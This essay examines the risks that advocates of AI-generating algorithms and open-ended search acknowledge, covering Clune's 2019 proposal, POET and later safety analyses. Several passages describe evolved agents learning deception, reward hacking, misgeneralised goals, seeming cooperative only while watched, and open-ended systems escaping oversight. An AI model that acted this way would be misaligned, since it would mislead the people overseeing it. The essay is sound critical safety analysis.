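# Risks acknowledged by advocates of AI-generating algorithms and open-ended AI

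## What AI-generating algorithms and open-ended search are

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is an algorithm that learns to produce general AI, so that people don't have to design it part by part. General AI is, roughly, AI at least as smart as humans. Open-ended search is a search that keeps producing new and varied results instead of optimising one fixed objective. The two ideas overlap enough that people often treat them as the same thing, and both are older than the current wave of AI systems. A fairly small group of researchers has argued in print for building one or both, and many of them have also published warnings about the dangers.

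### The manual path and the three pillars

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasted his proposal with what he called the manual approach, which he thought most of the field was following without saying so. In the first phase of that approach, researchers find the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as better memory modules, exploration methods and optimisers. In the second, they combine the blocks into one working machine. Clune listed dozens of candidate blocks but was doubtful about the second phase. He argued that the blocks interact in ways that are hard to predict, that a machine made of hundreds of opaque parts would be very hard to debug, and that small teams publishing a few papers a year aren't set up for a project on the scale of the Apollo program.

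He had two main reasons for thinking that an algorithm could do this work instead. The first was the history of machine learning, where computer vision researchers spent years designing by hand the features that a program should look for in an image, until networks that learned their own features began to outperform those programs around 2012. The second was evolution, a simple algorithm that produced the human mind. Evolution had a planet and billions of years to work with, so the research question is whether people can identify the parts of it that mattered and run them on computers they can afford.

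The proposal has three pillars:

- Learned architectures. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its units and connections. A search program tries many arrangements and keeps those that perform well after training. This was already working in 2019, when automated searches had beaten human designs on standard image-recognition tests.
- Learned learning algorithms, or meta-learning. An outer training loop exposes a network to many tasks and rewards it for getting quicker at tasks it has not met before. Some methods look for starting weights from which ordinary training picks up a new task fast. Others train a network whose internal activity comes to do the learning by itself.
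- Generated training environments. A learner needs tasks, in a sensible order, and here a program invents them. Clune called this the least-studied pillar and probably the hardest, because the program needs some reward for inventing *good* environments and nobody knew what that reward should be.

People still make choices under this scheme, such as what kinds of artificial neuron to start from. Clune objected to the label "evolutionary approach", since the outer loop could just as well use gradient-based methods. As of 2019 nobody had tried to combine the three pillars, so the AI-GA was a research programme and the dangers he associated with it were forecasts.

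### POET: courses and walkers that change together

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration of the third pillar. Its system generates obstacle courses and, in the same run, trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them.

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. It then repeats three steps. It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for instance by widening a gap, raising a stump or roughening the ground. It trains each walker on its own course. From time to time, it also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker whenever another does better.

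Filtering new courses by difficulty keeps the search progressing. A course can have offspring only once its walker scores at least 200 points on it, which generally means that the walker can reach the far end. POET then tests a walker inherited from the parent course on the offspring course, and keeps the new course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. This excludes courses that are currently too hard to learn from or too easy to teach anything. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved at 230 points, and a walker loses 100 points for falling. As the walkers improve, the range of acceptable courses shifts towards harder ones.

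Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. On three of these courses, with wide gaps, rough hills and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop at the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. Training on gradually harder courses leading up to the target did better, but did not match POET on the harder targets. When the team stopped POET from swapping walkers, it solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

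In one example from POET, a walker on the original flat course had settled into shuffling along on its knees, and more training did not break the habit. A descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to jump. POET moved that descendant back to the flat course, where it finished with a score of 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training.

The comparison somewhat favours POET, since POET had already solved every test course. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that POET cannot guarantee that it will reach a target chosen in advance. Open-ended search in general gives up this guarantee.

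### What makes a search open-ended

Ordinary optimisation, or directed search, works towards an objective that defines the desired outcome. POET uses directed search within each course to improve a walker's score, but its search across courses has no target outcome.

Advocates of open-ended search argue that for very ambitious goals, the objective is often useless as a guide. In an example Clune borrowed from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone trying to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting the best performers on IQ tests would make no progress, because every bacterium would score the same. Sometimes the objective also misleads. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food a little faster each year would probably have missed it. The advocates therefore want searches that collect many different stepping stones, without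 knowing which will matter.

In Lila Sciences' *What's a science startup doing with an open-endedness team*, Stanley defines open-endedness as "a divergent search through a space of possibilities" that keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely. Because "interesting" is hard to measure, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tried to replace it with something measurable in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

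Their definition needs a system, which produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, and an observer, who watches and tries to predict what comes next. An artifact can be anything the system puts out: a walker, a design, a proof. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's prediction error for the artifact at time $T$, when the observer has seen only the artifacts up to time $t$. The system shows *novelty* if

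$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and it is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended, for that observer, if and only if both conditions hold.

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, any future artifact would be followed by one the observer found more surprising. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues compare the observer to a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Each new line of work goes beyond what the student could have guessed, but reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones.

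Two kinds of television fail the test. A set that shows only static is learnable for a while, but it stops surprising the observer once they have worked out that it is uniform noise. A set that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels continues to surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help them predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition depends heavily on the observer. In another of the paper's examples, a system designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both new and learnable, a mouse can't learn from them, and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them. The classification also depends on time. Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for a human observer, but expect it to stop producing novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain that its settings allow. By the same reasoning, they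 hold that a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model) is not open-ended if its training data are fixed, because an observer who had modelled those data would eventually stop being surprised.

They concede that the learnability condition is strict, since a single misleading artifact would violate it, and they suggest a looser version in which extra history only has to be unlikely to hurt. A larger gap for assessing risk is that neither condition depends on whether an artifact is good or bad for people, so a system that produced an endless, instructive series of new poisons would meet both.

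### Two ideas that come apart

An AI-GA need not be open-ended. Clune gives the example of an algorithm that aims to produce an AI that can pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) and stops once it succeeds. An open-ended system also might not be an AI-GA, since one that endlessly invents new music might never produce general intelligence. But Clune thought the open-ended route was more likely to lead to general AI, which is why the two subjects share so much of their literature.

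In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune uses a third term, "self-improving AI", as another name for AI-generating algorithms. Self-improving AI is an AI system that changes its own code, tools or training to make its later versions perform better. The 2019 definition of an AI-GA does not require this. POET's main loop stays the same throughout a run, however good the walkers get. A warning about a system that rewrites itself therefore may not apply to a fixed program that breeds agents in a simulator, so it helps to check which kind an author means.

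### From simulated walkers to systems that write code

POET could vary only gaps, stumps, steps and roughness. Clune complained that it could never invent a door, a swimming world or a game of chess, and he wanted a way to describe any possible environment. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by much of the same team, described the remaining difficulty as balancing creativity against optimisation.

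Widening the space of possibilities makes it harder to search, because most of the possibilities in a very large space are useless. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the same obstacle through decades of work on self-improvement, where systems had to search low-level code or raw network weights. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine of 2003 was a design for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change was an improvement, but such proofs turned out to be very hard to construct.

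Foundation models changed this, because language models are trained on a great deal of human text and code. A language model tends to propose sensible changes to a program, whereas a random mutation would usually break it. It can also estimate, at least roughly, which results a person would find interesting. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggested using language models both to vary candidates and to select among them. They pointed to FunSearch, which evolves programs that express new mathematical results, and to Eureka, which evolves the code that defines a robot's reward. Scaling this approach beyond particular domains was still an open problem in 2024. Ren and colleagues divide the systems that have followed into those that update the model's own weights and those that change the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. These later systems include The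 AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning research, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

The change matters for safety because a program written by a language model can do anything the machine running it allows, whereas a bad POET course could at worst waste processor time.

### The main advocates

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, wrote the 2019 proposal and co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reported that the company raised more than $650 million within a few months. Kenneth Stanley, a senior author of the POET paper with Clune, ran an open-endedness team at OpenAI and now leads one at the research company Lila Sciences, according to his staff profile there, *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*. Joel Lehman also worked on POET and, with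 Stanley, developed novelty search, a method that rewards a program only for behaving differently from its predecessors. Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London and formerly a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, also co-founded Recursive (The Next Web, 2026). Edward Hughes was at Google DeepMind when he led the 2024 paper on open-endedness, which Rocktäschel co-wrote.

By 2026 some of these people were building what they had earlier described. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Recursive combined the two ideas, predicting that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation".

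### Four questions for every text

A warning from an advocate is unusual evidence. It comes from someone who knows the technology well and who also wants it to go ahead. Simply counting warnings would reward anyone who adds a worried paragraph to a paper, so each text faces the same four questions:

1. Is the danger specific? The text should name what goes wrong, in what kind of system and by what route. "AI may have negative consequences" fails.
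2. Is it weighed against the benefits? Listing both is not enough. The author should give some reason for thinking that one outweighs the other.
3. Is the mitigation concrete? The text should state what someone will do, who will do it and when, and how an outsider could check.
4. Was it carried out? This takes evidence from after the promise, such as a published test, a log or a follow-up paper.

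Two invented safeguards illustrate the third question. Suppose a laboratory writes, "We will take appropriate precautions to keep evolved programs contained." Nobody could show that it had broken this promise. Suppose it instead writes, "Before each run, the project's engineer blocks all outgoing connections from the test machine. A colleague from another team then tries to reach the internet from inside it, and we publish the script and the result with the paper." This version specifies who does what and when, and a stranger could read the result and rerun the script. That detail makes it possible to judge the safeguard, which may still be a poor one, since blocking the network does nothing about a program that gives its users harmful advice.

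These tests are the report's own, and none of the advocates agreed to them. They are also harder for some texts to meet than for others. In 2019 Clune was writing about systems that did not exist, so he could hardly have specified who should shut down which system. Researchers who report on a system they have already built and run have much less excuse for omitting such details.

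## The dangers set out in the 2019 proposal for AI-generating algorithms

Clune kept his warnings to one section near the end of *AI-GAs*. He set aside the broad question of whether anyone should build general AI, which he thought needed its own papers, and focused on four dangers that the AI-GA route adds. The process might take off without warning, the AI it produced might have worse values than a hand-built AI, people might understand that AI less well, and simulated agents might suffer along the way. In a 2026 essay, Clune still cited the paper as a warning about the particular risks of open-ended algorithms.

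Clune reported no experiments on these dangers and put no probability on any of them. His argument can show that a danger follows from certain assumptions. It also shows that a leading advocate took those assumptions seriously in 2019, when he expected many colleagues to find them fantastical. It can't show that the assumptions are true or that other advocates agreed. It helps to consider the assumptions separately, because later evidence bears on only some of them.

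### A process that starts without warning

Clune considered this the largest ethical concern specific to AI-GAs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI-GA is an attempt to start a process that carries on by itself until it produces intelligence above the human level.
2. The process needs several ingredients and a great deal of computation. While an ingredient is missing, even a large amount of computation achieves little.
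3. Nobody has the full list of ingredients, so a researcher can't tell beforehand which experiment will complete it.
4. Therefore the change could come abruptly, and the scientist responsible might find out only afterwards.

He compared this to the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes up to find that they have created sentient life. He thought this was far more conceivable with AI-GAs than with the manual path. He considered it unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he thought a large jump was possible even when nobody believed an AI-GA was close.

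The opening premise is too strong. Clune wrote that AI-GAs attempt a runaway process "by definition", but his Turing-test example shows that an AI-GA can also stop once it succeeds. The argument depends mostly on the claim about missing ingredients, and he gave no example of a search that did almost nothing for a long time and then advanced rapidly. The paper's nearest example is Innovation Engines, a system that generates images. When it found a useful structure for one kind of image, that structure spread rapidly to many other kinds, which reminded Clune of the Cambrian Explosion. But the search was already working before that happened. POET's difficulty filter kept its progress gradual, and anyone could follow that progress by looking at the courses.

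Two other claims in the paper make a sudden start more worrying, although Clune didn't connect them to it. He expected the search to require a huge amount of computation and its product to learn efficiently from few examples. If running the product also takes much less computation than the search, whoever succeeds will already have enough hardware to run a great many copies. He also listed as an advantage that small teams could start on AI-GAs right away, and a small team has fewer people who might notice that something has gone wrong. In 2019, however, the computation required was far out of reach, which limited what any small team could set off.

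Of the four dangers, this one depends heavily on the method. Ordinary training can also produce surprising abilities, but an AI-GA keeps changing what it trains and how it trains it, without a person approving each step.

### Values that competition might produce

Clune argues that people have less control over a machine produced by a search than over one they build piece by piece. He adds that whatever the search rewards will shape the resulting agent's values, and that some reward schemes might both speed up the search and make the agents it produces more dangerous.

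Clune gave the example of natural selection, "red in tooth and claw". A researcher who recreated the conditions of life on Earth might unintentionally produce an AI with human vices, such as violence, hatred, jealousy, deception and cunning, because those traits help an agent survive in a competitive simulated world. Clune pointed out that AI systems routinely surprise their builders with the strategies they find for scoring well. He also warned of a race. If the competitive method is faster, or people merely believe it is, some organisations will have a reason to use it despite the risks.

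The premise that competition leads to deception has gained support since 2019. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers optimised language models to win customers, voters and social media audiences. Performance rose modestly, while deception, disinformation and populist rhetoric rose disproportionately, even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), researchers had language-model agents compete in bidding, tracked their deception over repeated interactions, and concluded that deception wins when agents evolve. But the agents already had a deception rate above 0.84 before any evolution, and permission to deceive raised GPT-5's fabrication density from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving its win rate. In multi-turn bidding, some strong models won more often when the instructions didn't mention deception (0.80) than when they allowed it (0.66).

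So deceit isn't automatically an advantage, and these models didn't have to develop it from scratch, since they had learned from human text. Agents that evolve from nothing in a simulator would start without those habits, and neither study tests how competition would affect them. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* were also trained in a fairly ordinary way, so the danger seems to be a property of competitive training in general, which only some AI-GAs would use.

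POET mostly avoids competition between agents. Its walkers never meet, so they can't deceive each other. Clune thought it more promising to optimise training environments directly than to hope for an arms race between agents. But he didn't rule out competition. He suggested placing populations of agents in each generated world so that language and culture might emerge, and he thought that a search rewarding only novelty lacks the pressure that makes faster cheetahs replace slower ones.

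Two years earlier, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) had questioned in *Open-endedness* whether competition was what mattered. They argued that survival and competition are useful ideas for analysing evolution but don't tell a programmer how to write a search that keeps producing new things. As one alternative, they listed conditions Soros and Stanley had proposed in 2014, under which an individual must meet a minimum standard before it can reproduce but doesn't have to beat anyone. If they are right, the dangerous approach, competition, isn't the fast one, and developers have much less reason to race. But nobody had built a fully open-ended system with either approach, and a mistaken belief that competition was faster would be enough to start Clune's race.

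### The hope for "gentle cooperation"

The 2017 essay, a long article for general readers, also includes a few sentences of its authors' own remarks on danger. Its authors are close collaborators of Clune, whose 2019 paper contrasts with the essay in how it treats danger.

Stanley and colleagues wrote that the potential of open-endedness connects it to AI safety. They described the problem of value alignment, which is how to make sure that a powerful AI's objective includes human values, and suggested that open-endedness might help with it. It could be easier to work out which surroundings lead evolution towards such values than to define the values mathematically. Researchers might, for instance, build an artificial world where "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes". In support of this idea, they argued that an open-ended process produced human values in the first place.

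The essay names no danger specific to open-ended search. It calls only one thing dangerous, which is being dogmatic at such an early stage about the conditions open-ended search requires. It hardly describes what could go wrong or how.

Clune and his former co-authors agreed that the world an agent develops in shapes its values, but they expected opposite results. Clune's expectation seems better supported. A designer who wants to grow kindness has to know what the artificial world actually rewards, and Clune argued that designers often get this wrong. A world meant to favour cooperation might favour agents that only look cooperative while others are watching. The process that produced human kindness also produced every vice on Clune's list. The choice of environment presumably does make some difference, so the hope has some basis, but Stanley and colleagues gave no example of an artificial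 world that had produced the values they wanted.

### A product that people can't read

Clune begins his argument about understanding with a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Engineers who build a machine from modules know relatively well what each module learns and why. An AI-GA is more likely to produce one very large black box. People might eventually understand it, but that could take many years, and Clune thought the critical time for safety was right around when the first very powerful systems arrived.

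He then conceded that any extra opacity from an AI-GA might make no practical difference. Neural networks were already very hard to understand in 2019, when they were tiny compared with what general AI would probably need, and larger hand-designed ones might be inscrutable anyway. When he restated the downsides unique to AI-GAs in his conclusion, he did not include opacity.

The argument is also in tension with the opening of the paper, where Clune criticized the manual path because its final machine would be so hard to debug. In the safety discussion, he presented the same machine as the more understandable option. A machine can be hard to debug and still easier to understand than the alternative, but the advantage can't be large.

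The more of the design people leave to the search, the more opacity an AI-GA adds. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a critical blog post, distinguishes two cases. In an architecture search, a program adjusts a handful of readable settings in an algorithm that people wrote. In what the post calls "Outer As Lead Designer", the outer search determines what the inner algorithm fundamentally is, and people are left trying to understand what it does. Clune's worry applies to the second case, while the automated architecture searches that were already succeeding in 2019 were examples of the first.

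### The comparison with hand-built AI

Three of Clune's four arguments compare AI-GAs with a machine that engineers assemble from parts, but the foundation models that have since come to dominate the field are not built that way. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training objective, and the network develops its skills and values through training instead of having them added one at a time.

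On opacity, this leaves little of the comparison standing, much as Clune's concession anticipated. On values it is weaker than it was, because developers of ordinary models also shape behaviour indirectly, through data and rewards, and the *Moloch's Bargain* experiments show how that can go wrong. On sudden arrival, the 2019 paper contains a reassurance that has aged badly. Clune wrote that no amount of computation spent on training a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text would suddenly make it sentient. As a statement about sentience, this may still be correct. But he used it to argue that surprises belonged to the AI-GA path, and training on text has turned out to be a serious route to general ability. (The passage slides between intelligence and sentience throughout. A system can be dangerous because it is capable, whether or not it feels anything.)

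A complete AI-GA would still differ from ordinary training in how people could oversee it. In ordinary training, a team settles the architecture, the data and the objective before a run, and can examine the finished model before starting the next. A complete AI-GA would alter all three while running, so people would have fewer natural points at which to stop and inspect it. This claim is narrower than the one Clune made in 2019, but it still holds after the change in how people build AI.

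### Suffering among simulated agents

Clune's last concern, which he expected many readers to dismiss as science fiction, was partly about whether AI of any kind could have sensations such as pain or the taste of chocolate, which philosophers call qualia. Nobody knows how physical matter gives rise to qualia, and he saw no good reason to believe that sufficiently complex artificial agents would never have them. He asked readers to imagine a simulation of a whole human brain and body, down to each subatomic particle, and thought it would probably feel what the original feels.

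The remaining dangers are specific to AI-GAs. Evolution caused enormous animal suffering on the way to human intelligence. An algorithm that imitates evolution might also make its own agents suffer. That harm would happen during the search, even if the final AI turned out well.

The thought experiment's particle-by-particle copy of a person would include whatever produces feeling, even if nobody knows what that is. An AI-GA copies very little of biology, because the approach is meant to abstract from it. Someone could therefore accept the conclusion about the simulated human and still doubt that a network trained by POET feels anything when its two-legged walker falls and loses points.

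A large search would create and discard huge numbers of agents, so even a small chance that each one suffers could add up to serious expected harm. Suffering would be hardest to rule out in the late agents, which would be close to general intelligence.

Clune asked whether it would be right to run AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) that cause suffering if the suffering were essential to producing AI, or merely helpful. He also asked whether people should ban research into these algorithms and favour AI-GAs that involve no suffering, and how to weigh the agents' pain against the benefits to humans and the planet. He answered none of these questions. Earlier in the paper, he had described similar agents as a benefit, because AI-GAs might produce alien cultures to learn from and researchers would want to reverse engineer each new mind, as neuroscientists do with animals. If those minds can suffer,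 studying them in this way raises a separate ethical problem, which he didn't discuss.

### The remedies

Clune proposed remedies in four sentences. He called for investment in safety research specific to AI-GAs. He wanted AI-GA researchers to communicate constantly with AI safety researchers and, ideally, to do such research themselves. He also wrote that each AI-GA scientist must take precautions to try to ensure that the work is safe and that any resulting AI shares human values.

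None of this amounts to a concrete mitigation. Clune calls for investment without naming a funder or a sum. He identifies two groups who should communicate, but doesn't say what they should tell each other or what happens if a safety researcher objects to an experiment. He gives everybody a duty to take precautions but specifies none, so nobody could show that a scientist had neglected it. His suggestion that AI-GA researchers do safety work themselves comes closest, because outsiders can at least look for the papers. Clune co-wrote one the following year, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), which proposed research questions on controlling creative systems.

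More specific measures follow fairly directly from his own arguments. If a search might advance rapidly once it has enough computation, researchers could increase the computation in stages and test the agents at each stage. If competition for survival leads agents to deceive, researchers could avoid such competition, or test for deceit before scaling up. Clune did not propose any of these measures. If, as he claimed, the first scientist to succeed may not realise it until afterwards, precautions have to cover every serious AI-GA experiment, including those that look unpromising. The only safeguard he raised against suffering was a possible ban.

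No AI-GA existed in 2019, but POET was already running, and Clune could have described staged testing. The gap remained in 2023, when *OMNI* described a method for steering open-ended search with a model of what people find interesting. *OMNI* cites Clune's paper on unpredictability and still treats safe use as an open research question. It suggests that feedback from people or AI systems might help, and calls for research into how far such methods would work.

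### The decision to publish

Clune addressed the objection that, if AI-GA research is more dangerous, he should not publicize it or encourage more people to do it. He gave three reasons for doing so. He believed that technology does more good than harm on balance, though he admitted that AI-GAs might be an exception. He thought society was better off knowing about this path and its risks so that it could prepare. He also doubted that humanity would avoid the path if it proved to be the fastest.

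He reported that "very intelligent people" disagreed with making the idea public, that he had discussed it with them at length, and that the decision wasn't easy. He didn't identify them or set out their arguments. In his acknowledgements he thanked Stanley, Lehman and others, including Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who are known for work on AI policy, but he didn't say who held which view.

A likely objection is that a paper describing a possible shortcut to general AI helps careless developers as well as careful ones, and its author can't take it back. But most of the parts, including POET, architecture search and meta-learning, had already been published, so keeping quiet would have hidden only the way Clune combined them. He also wrote that raising such outcomes was risky for his career, which is some evidence that he meant the warnings, though not that they are correct.

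The larger difficulty is that Clune was recruiting people to work on AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) as well as disclosing the approach. The argument that society should know and prepare is a good reason to disclose it, but would apply equally to a paper that described AI-GAs and urged restraint. It does not support his request that society "substantially increase its investment" in them, or his pitch to researchers that the field was uncrowded and carried less risk of a rival publishing first. To justify those appeals, he also had to judge that the benefits of possibly getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks of getting it this way, and he stated in his conclusion that he ultimately believed this.

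## Why advocates expect open-ended search to be hard to control

In 2019, Clune warned that whatever a search rewards will shape the values of the agents it produces. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, explained how those values can end up far from what the designer wanted. They saw a basic tension between creativity and control, because the freedom that lets a search find good things nobody thought of also lets it find bad ones. It isn't obvious that a designer can prevent the bad ones without also losing the good ones.

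### Three levels of incentives

Their analysis separates three things that are easy to run together:

- The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, such as general AI. It includes safety even if nobody writes that down, because someone who wants general AI presumably wants it without anybody getting hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are the drives that an agent itself comes to act on, if the search produces agents that can learn.

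A reward can differ from what the designer wants. In directed search, the reward is nearly always a direct translation of the designer's goal, so a designer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. Even a direct translation can fail. A robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about surprises in evolutionary experiments, and one of its four categories covers rewards that didn't match what the experimenter meant.

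In open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to what the designer wants, rather than a direct statement of that goal. Someone who hopes for general intelligence might reward survival and reproduction, neither of which is a measure of intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to writing the rules of an economy. A designer can check fairly easily whether an accuracy score measures accuracy, but would probably have to run the search to find out whether rewarding survival leads to beneficial intelligence.

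An agent's own drives can also differ from the reward that shaped them. Hunger helped human ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the reward doesn't distinguish "reach a door" from "reach something red". If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may skilfully navigate to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call matching an agent's internal objective to the reward *inner alignment*, and matching the reward to the designer's intention *outer alignment*.

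Ecoffet and colleagues adapted their three levels from this work and from a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* describes how Ortega and Maini sorted safety problems into specification (whether the reward matches the intended goal), robustness (whether the behaviour holds up in new conditions) and assurance (whether people can understand and control the system).

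Both gaps also appear in ordinary training. Rohin Shah, in *AN 115 AI safety research problems in the AI GA framework*, expected the safety work needed to look very similar to that for general AI built with reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, with differences in difficulty but not in kind. That seems right about the types of failure, but the difference in difficulty could be large. A designer who catches the vacuum cleaner cheating can change the reward and roughly predict the result, but one who changes the conditions for survival in an artificial world has to wait many generations to see the effect.

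### When agents outgrow what made them

Ecoffet and colleagues used biological evolution as their main case and analysed it as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, encoded nothing about that goal, yet evolution produced human intelligence. The agent incentives, such as sexual desire, were proxies that used to lead to reproduction, but birth control now lets people act on them without reproducing.

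Ecoffet and colleagues see humans' divergence from the evolutionary incentive to reproduce as good, whereas most safety researchers treat it as a failure. Reason first evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to examine their own desires and pursue other ends. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would regard love, justice, creativity and intellectual life as waste. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute "nearly everything of moral worth" to humans transcending the incentives that made them, and suggest that it may be desirable for artificial agents to do the same.

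The safety objection is that human designers would be in the position of natural selection, which did not control what its products came to care about. If Anyone Builds It's *A lot of people want kids*, a page that accompanies a book on superintelligence, argues that people don't really care about spreading their genes, even when they want children. For example, sperm and egg banks have to pay donors. The page also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. Many parents would presumably accept it if it proved safe, even though the child would then carry none of their genes. If AIs cared about kindness only in the way that people care about genetic fitness, they might eventually satisfy that drive with something worthless to humans.

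I think the objection defeats any general claim that outgrowing one's incentives is good. Humans approve of having outgrown theirs because they judge the change by the values they ended up with, and an AI that outgrew its incentives might approve of its new values for the same reason. Natural selection has no interests, so people wronged nobody when they stopped serving it, but an AI that outgrew its incentives could harm its designers and bystanders. It also matters which incentives an agent outgrows. An agent that abandoned the cunning it needed in a competitive simulator might well become safer, but one that abandoned a drive to help people would not.

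Ecoffet and colleagues were cautious about this. They discussed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's ability and its goals are independent, so a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips while fully understanding how trivial that is. They thought the thesis had relatively strong philosophical support and that such a system seemed possible, even though humans can partly transcend their inborn desires. They also noted that agents might be more likely to converge on human moral judgments if moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively correct, were true. Philosophers dispute moral realism, so it's a weak basis for a safety plan. Ecoffet and colleagues concluded only that open-ended search may be in fundamental tension with safety approaches that specify an agent's goals from above.

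### How far the evolution analogy goes

Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy, but say in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* criticizes it in more detail, arguing that we can learn almost nothing about ordinary AI training from evolution. Evolution adjusts genomes slightly once per generation, while each brain learns from scratch and makes, by the essay's rough estimate, 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Ancient and modern humans are therefore separate training runs in different environments. If so, modern obesity is not a clear example of an agent that learned in one setting and then failed in another.

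This argument defends ordinary training better than it defends AI-generating algorithms. Clune's second pillar is an outer loop that searches for learning algorithms, which is much more like evolution. But the essay also argues that nobody would want to copy evolution's extreme imbalance between the levels, because it wastes computation. One well-known meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later work found that removing almost all of it made little difference. So the analogy applies to AI-GAs to some extent, depending on design choices. It applies less directly to recent systems that search with language models, because those models start with a great deal of human knowledge.

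Another essay, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, disputes the claim that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, and suggests that the human case may even be weak evidence that AI will continue to pursue human values. The maze example requires no assumptions about human history, so I'd give it more weight than the evolution example.

### Does novelty make a system uncontrollable?

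Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-endedness is unpredictable by definition, because its novelty condition guarantees that less predictable artifacts always lie ahead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the fixed reward at least gives people reason to expect high-reward behaviour.

They then define risk. Let $h(A)$ be the harm an artifact $A$ causes, $M_t$ the observer's knowledge at time $t$, and $R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$ the risk as estimated at that time. With $\epsilon$ as the highest acceptable risk, a safety certificate issued at time $t$ fails if an artifact at some later time $u$ is within the limit but another, at a still later time $v$, is over it:

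$$R_t(A_u)\le\epsilon<R_t(A_v),\qquad t<u<v.$$

In other words, an overseer who approves the system because its next artifacts look acceptable may have learned little about later ones.

The definitions don't show that this will happen, because neither novelty nor learnability depends on whether an artifact is harmful. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel condition for alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The learnability condition partly offsets the problem, because an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it. The derivation therefore supports repeated testing during a run but doesn't show that control is impossible.

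Ecoffet and colleagues found mixed evidence in nature. Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence would probably not appear again if someone replayed the history of life, but *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reviews data suggesting that evolution is partly predictable. Individual mutations are unpredictable, but separate groups of organisms have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes. A designer might therefore be able to forecast the general character of a result but not its details.

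Interventions have a mixed record too. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the intended problem. People succeeded when they selected directly for the trait they wanted and could inspect every animal, and failed when they released a species into an ecosystem and hoped it would have the intended effect. If this pattern holds for software, shaping the agents after a search may be easier than steering the search itself, though Ecoffet and colleagues warned that lessons from nature might not generalise.

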